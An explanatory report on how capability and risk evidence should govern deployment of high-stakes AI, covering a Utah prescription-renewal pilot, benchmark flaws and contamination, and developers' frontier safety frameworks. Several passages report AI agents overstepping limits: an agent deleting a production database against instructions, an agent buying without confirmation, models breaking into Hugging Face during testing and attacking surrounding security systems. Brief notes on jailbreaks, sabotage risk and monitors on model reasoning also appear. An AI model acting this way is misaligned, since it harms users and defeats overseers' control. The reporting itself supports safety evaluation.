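# What capability measures should govern deployment decisions for high-stakes AI systems?

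## What does a deployment decision decide?

A deployment decision allows a given AI system to do specified work under stated conditions. AI systems now renew prescriptions, drive taxis, move money and carry out long jobs on company computers without a person watching each step, and someone has to approve each system before it starts. The decision matters most for high-stakes systems, whose errors can cause death, serious injury, large losses or irreversible harm.

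Regulators have made such decisions since at least 1995, when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees medical devices, authorized its first AI-enabled device. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) puts the total authorized at about 1,450, most of them in radiology, cardiology and neurology. As of June 2026, none of them seemed to use generative AI, which produces text, images or other content in response to almost any request.

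This difference affects how a device can be tested. If a program takes in a chest scan and reports a finding, a tester can run it on a representative sample of scans. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the FDA conceding that a generative device's range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large for this kind of test. It is an open question what else could show that such a device is ready. The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, collects possible answers and asks for comment; it is neither draft nor final guidance.

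### A system and its use

A model is the trained network that produces the outputs. It is always deployed as part of a system, which also includes the tools it can operate, the instructions it runs under and the people who check it.

A written approval can set both what an AI system may do and how people supervise it, as a pilot in Utah shows. Since about the start of 2026, the health technology company Doctronic has operated an AI system there that renews prescriptions under an agreement with the state. The agreement covers renewals of 30, 60 or 90 days for drugs that a licensed prescriber has already ordered. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the system may not handle controlled substances, start a new drug or alter a treatment plan, and it must pass a case to a physician when the information conflicts or the case becomes complex.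 Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that the company narrowed the scope further, to 191 common drugs. The agreement also sets the supervision for each phase. In Phase One, a physician approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In Phase Two, the physician reviews the prescription soon after it has gone out, and in Phase Three, clinicians check a random sample.

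In Phase One, a bad renewal reaches a patient only if a physician also misses the error. By Phase Three, most renewals will reach the pharmacy without a physician's review. Even if the model stays the same, evidence that justifies Phase One may be far too weak to justify Phase Three. The state therefore treats the phases as separate decisions and allows the next phase only after the current one has shown consistent safety.

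Safety engineers have long worked this way. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a humanoid robot that could work in a care home or a factory. In the care home it works close to frail people who move unpredictably, so engineers have to limit the force of its contact. In the factory the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, whose main need is a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work. The paper also describes how hard it is to approve a component as safe without knowing how it will be used. A car-industry standard permits this, but even for an electric motor the analyst must consider every arrangement of motors and wheels that a customer might choose, which takes more effort than analyzing one specific car. A general-purpose language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

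The FDA's discussion paper also leans toward evaluating the final device as users encounter it. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary, stresses that the device's manufacturer would be responsible for this evaluation, even if another company built the underlying model. How a model is used also determines whether the FDA has authority over it. US law excludes software for a health facility's administration from the definition of a medical device, so a model that drafts appointment letters is outside the FDA's authority, while the same model inside a product that diagnoses patients may well be subject to it.

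Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that, with a few exceptions, questions about safety can't be answered without specifying a context. For example, the text of a phishing email can be an ordinary request to click on a link, while the malicious content is on the linked page, which the model never sees. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, objects that some safety measures do belong in the model and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves grant part of this, because some content, such as sexual imagery of children, is harmful however it is used. The disagreement matters little when deciding whether to deploy a system for specified work, because judging its output still requires context, such as which patient a dose is for.

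### Who decides

Several parties make deployment decisions. A developer decides whether to release a model, and the hospital, bank or employer that buys a system decides what to let it do. A professional body may set conditions, and a regulator may have to approve, though much office software has no regulator.

Several of these parties disagreed over a pilot in Utah. Doctronic proposed using AI to renew prescriptions and submitted a deployment and safety plan. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can temporarily waive rules for a trial, vetted and approved the plan and kept the power to cancel the pilot. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that state and federal law do not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived the requirements and the FDA signaled that it did not plan to intervene. In April 2026,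 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter recommending immediate suspension. The board said it had learned of the pilot only after the system was live. State officials declined to suspend it, saying that a physician was still reviewing every renewal, and noted that the board's role was advisory.

The choice of decision-maker matters because these parties have different knowledge and incentives. The developer knows most about the model and earns money if it is deployed. The buyer knows the work but often has little means of testing the product. Vaidya (2026) reported in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing health care providers are lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible for how generative devices perform, on the grounds that the makers are best equipped to evaluate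 them. But the developer's evidence is also the evidence that most needs checking. Utah's published results for the first five months of its Doctronic pilot rest on reviews by the company's own physicians, and the state has since begun an independent review. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* states that about three months into the pilot, nobody had reported a serious safety incident and the office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit.

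Deciding how much risk is acceptable is not a technical question, unlike estimating how much risk a system carries. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) regard regulators as ultimately the most legitimate judges of acceptable risk.

### Capability, reliability and risk

People often conflate capability, reliability and risk when they discuss how "good" an AI system is. Capability is what the system can do when it performs well. Testers usually report it as an average score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Reliability covers how consistently the system performs, how it handles changed conditions, how well it signals likely failure, and how bad its failures are. Risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity.

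A system's capability can easily differ from its reliability, and an average score doesn't show the difference. Suppose two systems each process 90% of a company's invoices correctly. One always fails on the same tenth, such as invoices in foreign currencies, so the office can send those to a clerk. The other has a one in ten chance of getting any invoice wrong, and nobody can tell which ones it got wrong.

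*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that a highly capable AI agent, a system that acts through software tools as well as answering questions, can be erratic, while a less capable one can be dependable within its limits. The paper cites agents that had seemed capable in internal assessments but then failed in use. Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation. A couple of incidents can't show how common such failures are, but the researchers also tested 15 models and found that reliability was improving more slowly than accuracy.

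An AI system's risk depends on how it is used as well as on the system itself. Rabanser and colleagues observe that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work, but unacceptable without that oversight. The FDA's paper builds this into a grid, as Lenz (2026) explains in *Regulating a Moving Target*. One axis runs from software that only informs to software that acts with full autonomy, and the other runs from limited to severe consequences of relying on a wrong output. As autonomy grows, human oversight shrinks and an error becomes more likely to do harm.

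A more accurate system can carry more risk. In a hypothetical example, System A fails in 2% of cases, and each failure costs $100. Its expected loss, meaning the average loss per case over a long run, is 0.02 × $100, or $2. System B fails in only 1% of cases, but while 99% of its failures also cost $100, the other 1% cost $1 million each. Its average failure therefore costs 0.99 × $100 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,099, which makes its expected loss 0.01 × $10,099, or about $101 per case. System B fails half as often as System A, yet its expected loss is about fifty times as high. It would have the lower expected loss only if the rare failure cost less than $10,100.

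Expected loss is also an average, and it requires a monetary value for every harm, which is awkward when the harm is a death. It also understates how much a $1 million loss matters to a firm that could not survive it. Rabanser and colleagues similarly exclude safety from their overall reliability score because averaging would hide rare catastrophes. Some older industries set limits directly on risk. Koessler and colleagues report that British nuclear regulation treats a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

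### Floors and ceilings

Scores can affect deployment decisions in two opposite ways, which people often conflate when they argue about "thresholds." A competence threshold is the minimum performance a system must reach before anyone trusts it with a task. If a model's capability exceeds a danger threshold, its developer may not release it without stronger safeguards. In their own documents, developers call the danger threshold a "capability threshold," which makes it easy to confuse with the first kind. Google DeepMind calls it a "critical capability level," and its framework set such levels for capabilities including help with biological threats and the automation of cyberattacks.

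A high score on practical biology is a reason for a company to choose an AI assistant for its laboratory, but it is also a reason for a developer worried about biological weapons to hold the model back. No set of test questions can fully separate the useful ability from the dangerous one because, as Narayanan and Kapoor note, most of what a would-be attacker would ask concerns synthetic biology in general.

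When a score serves as a floor, the dangerous mistake is an overestimate, which lets an unready system through, but when it serves as a ceiling, the dangerous mistake is an underestimate. Repeated attempts also matter differently in the two cases. A patient needs the renewal to be right this time, whereas an attacker who can try a hundred times may need only one success, so even a system that is too unreliable to put to work can be dangerous.

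Finally, a floor applies to one system in its stated use, while a ceiling has to cover anything anyone might do with the model. A developer setting a ceiling must therefore judge the model before knowing the context, an approach Narayanan and Kapoor distrust. Koessler and colleagues accept it as a practical compromise because they think limiting risk would be better in principle, but risk estimates are still too unreliable to base the decision on.

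### Grounds for saying yes

Someone deciding whether a system meets the minimum capability for deployment could rely on general benchmark scores, assuming that a system that does well on broad tests of knowledge and problem-solving will do well at the job. They could also assess its reliability and reasoning by checking whether it performs steadily, recognizes when a task is beyond its ability, and reaches its answers in a way that should hold up in unfamiliar cases. Or they could compare the system with the people who do the work now.

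Real approvals mix these grounds. Utah's officials have relied on the human comparison, and slides from the State of Utah report that clinicians agreed with the AI's recommendations as often as they agreed with each other. In early data from a small sample, reviewing physicians endorsed 91% of the system's recommendations to renew. The FDA is considering what Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) calls a "competency-based approach," with benchmark tests followed by confirmation under clinical conditions. This approach is similar in form to medical licensing, which is different from requiring a device to perform as well as a doctor.

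The comparison with doctors also supplies an argument against relying on scores at all. Surgeons, pilots and drivers qualify with less than full marks and make mistakes throughout their careers, yet society rightly trusts them with dangerous work. So a near-perfect score cannot be necessary for trust. A high score does not seem sufficient either, since nobody would let someone perform surgery with only a written exam as a credential. Readiness must therefore be something else that good practitioners have, perhaps sound judgment or the habit of catching their own errors, and meeting a score threshold is only weak evidence that an AI system has it.

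## What do benchmark scores show about performance in use?

A benchmark score's value as evidence depends on how testers produced it. They choose a quality to measure, such as mathematical reasoning, and a kind of task that should reveal it. They then collect a limited number of items, write an answer key, and decide what instructions, tools and time the system will get. They run the system on every item, mark the outputs and report the average.

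FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI, is a simple example. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the model receives one problem at a time and can reason in writing and run Python code. It can use up to a million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, but must submit an answer once it has used 660,000. The answer is a short program that returns a mathematical object, often a whole number. A correct answer earns one point, and a wrong or missing answer earns zero. Tier 4, the hardest part, has 43 problems, two of them public. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for a model released in September 2026, reports a Tier 4 score of 97.6%, which corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems.

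FrontierMath does not penalize wrong guesses, which alone makes it unlike most high-stakes work. A clinic, for example, would much rather have a system refer a patient to a doctor than guess at a dose. A benchmark score can predict performance in a job only if the test conditions match the conditions of use, the tasks represent the job, the answer key is right, and the model has not seen the items in training. Researchers have documented failures of each of these conditions.

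### Tasks that represent the job

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its designers say it measures. Psychologists developed the idea for traits that nobody can observe directly, such as personality, and the same difficulty arises with a model's "reasoning" or "safety." For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading research conferences. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53.4% of the papers presented evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than a third compared their results with those from a more realistic setting, the comparison that someone deciding on deployment most needs.

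A test can be unrepresentative in ways that are easy to overlook. Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that reuses questions from AIME, a mathematics competition that students take without calculators. The examiners choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score wouldn't predict how well a model handles large numbers, which language models have struggled with.

The review's percentages are approximate because experts who coded the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). It also covered only conference papers, so it missed tests that companies publish without peer review.

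Even a test with representative tasks loses information when testers reduce its results to an average. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, compare this to high jumping. Knowing that an athlete reliably clears two meters is more useful than knowing that they cleared 85% of their attempts, because the percentage depends on how high the bars were. The researchers therefore label benchmark items by how much they demand of each of 18 capabilities, such as working memory, and estimate the level of each demand at which a system starts to fail. They also asked 410 employees how much each capability matters in their work. Matching these ratings with a system's estimated capabilities produces a shortlist of tasks worth trying. It does not show that the system is good enough for any of them, because the employees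 rated how important each capability was, not how much of it a task requires. Prunty and colleagues say the method does not replace a pilot.

### Wrong answer keys

Many FrontierMath problems were faulty even though expert mathematicians wrote and reviewed them. After second reviews of a random subsample, Epoch AI estimated that about 1 in 20 problems had errors. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The version released that June corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the set. Scores from before and after the correction are not directly comparable, and anyone who relied on the earlier estimate would have attributed too many of a model's wrong answers to the model rather than to faulty problems.

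Automatic marking can fail in the same way. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks taken from public software projects. The model has to fix a reported problem in the code, and passes only if its fix satisfies tests it cannot see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that one of the company's models had not solved consistently. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one task, the tests required a function called "get_annotation," but that name was not in the task description, so a correct fix that used another name would have failed.

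OpenAI audited only tasks that its model did not reliably solve, so the flaw rate across the whole benchmark is probably lower than among the audited tasks. But the 82 flawed tasks are still about 16% of the benchmark's 500. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so flawed tasks could account for much of the remaining 19.1 points.

An error in a benchmark's answer key usually makes a good system look worse than it is, which is the safer mistake when a system must reach a minimum score to be deployed. Contamination, the presence of test questions in the training data, inflates scores, so a system that isn't competent enough may pass.

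### Items the model has seen before

Contamination occurs when test items or their answers are in a model's training data. The model can then score well by recalling answers it could not have worked out. SWE-bench Verified was especially vulnerable to contamination because its tasks and solutions were public. To check for it, OpenAI had one model question three others, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, about each task for up to 15 turns. For some tasks, all three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task description. Gemini 3 Flash needed only a task's ID number to do so. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its written reasoning for one of them drew on the software's later release notes. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

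This kind of probing can detect that a model has seen test material, but it doesn't measure how many points the model gained as a result. Testing the model on newer items gives a better idea. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that models might have seen these older flaws, so it built a second version from flaws of the previous three months. Astra scored 39.0% on that version, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. The newer flaws may be harder to exploit, so contamination may not explain the whole drop. Whatever the cause, the 100% score would have been 61 points too high as a forecast for new flaws. The ranking of the two models stayed the same.

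Keeping test items private protects a test, provided they really are private. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to part of it. In the old version, it could see 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems and their solutions. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro had solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it could not. Contamination would produce the opposite pattern, although the difference was not statistically significant. GPT-6 Astra missed only one private problem, so it must have solved nearly all of those withheld from OpenAI. Its score of 97.6% looks like a real achievement in mathematics.

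### Scores near the maximum

GPT-6 Astra's score of 97.6% also makes Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* much less useful for comparing the best systems, because a better model could gain at most one more problem. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. GPT-5 Pro had scored 13% on Tier 4, and GPT-5.4 Pro later scored 38%, both on the uncorrected version.

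When models all score near the top of a benchmark, very different systems can look alike. OpenAI lists scores for six models on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. All six score between 92.6% and 96.0%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash comes second with 95.3%. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, where models carry out tasks through the command line, Gemini 3.8 Flash comes last with 19.1%, while the other five score between 37.3% and 57.9%. A company that used GPQA scores to choose a model to run its servers would have had no warning of Gemini 3.8 Flash's weaker command-line performance.

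A saturated test can still serve as a minimum requirement. If a job needs graduate-level scientific knowledge, all six models have probably met that requirement, so the decision has to depend on something else.

### Mathematics problems and paid projects

The benchmark in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is much closer to a job than FrontierMath is. It contains 240 projects, most of them past work bought from freelancers. The projects include product designs, animations, architectural plans and data analyses. Each consists of a written brief, the files needed for the work and the product that a professional made. The professionals took a median of 11.5 hours per project and a mean of 28.9 hours.

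An AI agent gets the brief and the files and must produce the whole product. Human evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. They make one overall judgment because Mazeika and colleagues found that a product could satisfy a detailed checklist and still fall short of professional standards. The main score, called the automation rate, is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

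In October 2025, the best AI agent did work at least as good as a professional's on 2.5% of freelance projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra therefore falls short of a professional on about four out of five projects, even though it solves almost every problem on one of the hardest mathematics tests.

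The two results are compatible because they measure different things. A FrontierMath problem is fully stated in text and has one correct answer that a computer can check. A freelance project can involve many files and formats, and much of its quality, such as whether a design looks right, is hard to specify in advance. A client may reject the whole product for one serious fault. The index also sets a demanding standard, because the professional's product counts as a success by definition, but a second freelancer given the same brief might not always match it.

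The Remote Labor Index leaves out projects that require talking to the client, work such as search-engine optimization whose results take time to appear, and back-end programming, which evaluators could not easily judge on their web platform. A score of 41.3% therefore doesn't mean that an agent could take over 41.3% of freelance work. A firm that needs architectural drawings also can't tell from the overall score how well the agent produces them.

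*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two that score highest on its index of general capabilities.

### People who use the system

The agent in the freelance projects received a complete brief, but members of the public who ask a chatbot about their symptoms may not know what to tell it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured how much difference this makes in a randomized study led from Oxford.

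Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about conditions ranging from a common cold to a subarachnoid hemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). They revised each scenario until they agreed on the right course of action, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions each scenario might indicate.

The researchers then recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups consulted a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, and most chose a search engine or a trusted health website. Participants read a scenario as though it were happening to them, chose a course of action and named the conditions they thought relevant. Each group gave 600 responses.

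When given the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The chatbots did not measurably help these participants, since the control group had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition and chose the right action about as often.

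Each model named a relevant condition more than 90% of the time when given the full scenario, but only 66% to 73% of the time in conversation with users. The transcripts show that users often left out information the model needed. Of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, 16 began with an incomplete description, and the user mentioned further symptoms later in only 7 of those.

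Many users also left a relevant condition out of their answer after the chatbot had mentioned it. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34.0% were right. Of the conditions that users went on to list, 38.7% were right, so users were barely able to tell the good suggestions from the bad. The models were also inconsistent. When two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid hemorrhage in very similar words, one was correctly told to seek emergency care, but the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

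A standard benchmark would not have predicted these results. The researchers tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, which is based on medical licensing exams. The models mostly passed, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well people did when using them. In several cases, a model scored above 80% while its users scored below 20%. Simulated patients, played by a language model, were not a good substitute for the participants either. They named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people, and did not show which scenarios real people would find hard.

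The study is limited because its participants were not ill and it tested models from 2024. *Quality, readability, and clinical-risk signals of default public-interface LLM responses* scored 110 answers that five newer public chatbots gave in May 2026 to questions about vascular disease and surgery, and 107 received the top mark for agreement with guidelines. But the researchers scored only each chatbot's first response and did not test what a patient would do after reading it. They concluded that the results do not establish that patients can safely rely on the answers unsupervised. The 2024 models also did well when they answered alone, so it would take another trial with people to show whether newer models have solved the problem with users.

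### What a score can rule out

Trials of this kind are slow. Bean and colleagues needed about eight weeks to collect data on three models and published their results 16 months later, after developers had released much better models. A developer can run an automated benchmark as soon as a new model is ready, repeat it after every update and compare the results with competitors' results. No trial with human participants can match that pace, and a buyer considering twenty products could not run a trial for each.

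Benchmark scores also give some evidence of performance on tasks outside the benchmark, because scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together. GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol on every capability test for which OpenAI published scores for both, in fields as different as chemistry, computer use and reading sheet music. OpenAI chose which tests to publish, and the gains ranged from less than one point to more than 90, but such a consistent pattern would be unlikely if each test measured only skill at that test. The pattern is less useful for choosing between developers. Claude Fable 5.1 scores lower than GPT-6 Astra on FrontierMath (87.8% against 97.6%) but higher on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad academic test (65.0% against 57.2%).

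Benchmark scores are most useful to a deployment decision when they rule a system out. If a job requires a certain skill and a sound test shows that the system lacks it, the system is not ready. In the medical study, the models chose the right course of action only 56.3% of the time, even when given a doctor's complete description of the case. That figure alone was reason enough not to let them decide unsupervised who needs an ambulance, and measuring it required no human participants.

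This reasoning works only if the answer key is right and the system has the same tools and instructions in the test as in use. A failing result can also go out of date quickly. An employer who rejected AI agents for freelance work in October 2025, when the best one succeeded on 2.5% of projects, would have had good reason to look again 13 months later, when the best score was 41.3%.

A high score shows that the system answered most of a particular set of items correctly under the test's conditions, but it can't establish readiness in the same way. In the medical study, the models' 94.9% accurately measured how often they could name a relevant condition from a full description. It would have been a mistake to treat that score as a forecast of what patients would learn by talking to the models. Bean and colleagues recommend that developers and regulators test such systems with real users before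 the public relies on them for medical advice.

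## How do AI developers use capability thresholds to decide on release?

Developers of the most capable models also use tests to rule out dangerous abilities. Before Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind releases a new model, its staff check whether the model could, for instance, help someone make a biological weapon or break into well-defended computers. Each company has published a framework that describes these checks and the safeguards it will add if a model has such an ability.

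### From threshold to safeguard

The three frameworks follow much the same procedure. A developer names a capability that could lead to a catastrophe and works out who might use it and how. It then sets a danger threshold, usually a written description of what a model would have to be able to do. Its staff, often with outside experts, test the model and judge whether it fits the description. If it does, the developer has to strengthen its safeguards before release, and sometimes before continuing training.

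Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In announcing the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) explains that it built the original on "if-then" commitments, under which the company must apply stricter safeguards if a model exceeds a certain capability level. One set of safeguards, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), is aimed mainly at keeping chemical and biological weapons from people with modest resources and expertise. To meet it, Anthropic built classifiers, separate programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content. It has applied ASL-3 to the relevant models since May 2025.

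OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two capability levels, High and Critical. A model at the Critical level needs stronger safeguards during development as well as before release, because a model that can attack computers unaided could do harm while still inside the company. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (May 2024) uses early-warning tests meant to flag a model before it reaches one of the company's critical capability levels. When a test flags a model, the company draws up a response plan.

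Developers' commitments to act on capability thresholds are mostly self-imposed. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and California's law also requires large developers to follow the framework they publish. But companies still choose their own thresholds and can change them.

In February 2026, Anthropic revised its policy to separate the safeguards it plans to adopt whatever its competitors do from a more ambitious list that it recommends to the whole industry. It no longer promises to meet the ambitious list on its own. One reason is that some of the strictest safeguards may be beyond what any single company can achieve. The research organization RAND has judged that protecting a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) against the most capable state hackers is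 "currently not possible."

The policy requires Anthropic to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and to submit these reports to outside reviewers in certain circumstances. It also requires a public roadmap of safety work, but the roadmap's goals are targets the company will grade itself against, "rather than being hard commitments." According to the policy's change log (Anthropic, 2026), version 3.2 later gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 took effect on May 26, 2026.

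### Results that settle nothing

The February rewrite was made partly because Anthropic had found the thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company could not tell whether they had crossed it.

When Anthropic's models did badly on quick tests of biological knowledge, the company could argue convincingly that the risk was low, since a model that cannot answer the questions is unlikely to guide anyone through making a biological weapon. By February 2026 its models passed most of these tests, so it could no longer make that argument. But passing did not show that the risk was high, because a weapon-maker also needs materials, practical skill and the ability to work out why an experiment has failed, and a written test measures little of that. Anthropic concluded that the tests could not show whether the risk was low or high.

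A more direct approach is to test whether a model helps beginners in a laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work with either AI models or ordinary internet resources. Together, the tasks resembled the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core set of tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%).

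This is only partly reassuring about the models of mid-2025, because so few people finished that the trial could not have detected even a doubling of the success rate. The AI group also did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. In cell culture, for example, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied a novice's chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62 (a large help).

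Anthropic, which has supported a large laboratory trial, complains that such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. The results are therefore out of date for the model being considered for release.

Faced with this ambiguity, the company has erred on the side of caution. It treated Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, as having reached its lower biological threshold, which covers known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons and had been revised in May. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that such tests would warn of a sudden jump in ability.

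Anthropic had a similar problem with its threshold for automating AI research. In February it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold, but admitted that ruling out that the model had reached it was becoming harder and depended on "assessments that are more subjective than we would like." It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, much as it would have if the model had crossed the threshold.

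A company that is unsure whether its model has crossed a capability threshold can add safeguards as a precaution, without proving that they are necessary. This approach works less well when the company wants others to act. Anthropic had hoped that competitors and governments would respond when a model crossed a threshold, but it found that it could persuade few of them when it was unsure whether a model had done so.

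### OpenAI's decision on Astra

The evidence was much clearer for Astra, the first model that OpenAI placed at its Critical level for cybersecurity. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out this level of ability. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra had reached it.

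A model counts as Critical if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems and turn them into working attacks, all without human help. It also counts as Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

OpenAI used benchmarks and expert assessments. Astra scored 39.0% on the newer version of ExploitBench, which consisted of 20 serious flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. During this test, Astra also found two unreported flaws and used them in an attack.

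In the expert-led tests, the model attacked a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built an attack that, when the browser opened a web file, escaped the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary account full control of the machine.

The 39.0% average hardly matters here because the experts had seen several attacks work, though it would be a poor result for a competence threshold. OpenAI still had to use its judgment, because the first condition mentions "many" critical systems, while the expert assessments OpenAI described covered a browser and an operating system. The company could reasonably treat that as enough, since underestimating a model's danger is worse than overestimating it.

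The framework then required safeguards against people using Astra for attacks and against Astra taking harmful, unauthorized actions. Unauthorized actions had become a pressing concern in July, when other OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI paused some training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks to strengthen its defenses, and held back certain large training runs for longer.

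OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions), compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in twelve still got past the model, so OpenAI also relies on classifiers, closer monitoring of high-risk accounts and a team that responds to new jailbreaks.

To test for unauthorized actions, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra extremely hard hacking tasks and a tempting opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI also added monitors that check Astra's reasoning and actions and can stop it.

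OpenAI concluded that these safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm and released the model later in September. It planned to limit advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first and then extend access to others who defend computer systems.

The threshold led OpenAI to delay development, pay for new safeguards and restrict part of the product. The framework defines in some detail how capable a model must be to count as Critical, but it is much vaguer about how safe the model must then become. It sets no number for "sufficiently," and OpenAI, which wanted to sell Astra, decided for itself whether it had met the standard.

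### How much risk is too much?

A risk threshold would address this gap directly because it limits the likelihood and severity of harm, whereas a capability threshold describes what a model can do. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung give the example of a rule that an AI system must not add more than a certain number of percentage points to the chance that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of economic damage.

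They consider risk thresholds more principled because people want to limit harm itself. A model's ability to find software flaws matters only because of what someone might do with it, which depends on how many attackers there are, how good the defenses are and what safeguards surround the model. A risk threshold accounts for all of this. It also lets a company apply the same standard to biological and cybersecurity risks, and makes it harder for the company to decide that a profitable model's abilities are acceptable once it has seen the test results.

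They recommend first agreeing on a tolerable level of risk, then working out which capabilities would exceed it, and basing release decisions mainly on those capabilities. A made-up example shows how this would work and why it is difficult. Suppose society will accept at most 0.002 additional successful biological attacks a year, or one every 500 years, because of a given model. Analysts believe that two groups attempt such an attack each year and that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding without AI. The expected number of successful attacks without AI is then 2 × 0.001 = 0.002 a year, so a model crosses the capability threshold if it more than doubles each group's chance of success.

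If there are actually twenty groups, the expected number of attacks without AI is 0.02 a year, and the same limit allows the model to raise each group's chance by only a tenth, from 0.1% to 0.11%. Nobody can count secret groups accurately enough to know which figure is right. Past attacks are too few to check the estimate against, and attackers change their methods when defenses improve.

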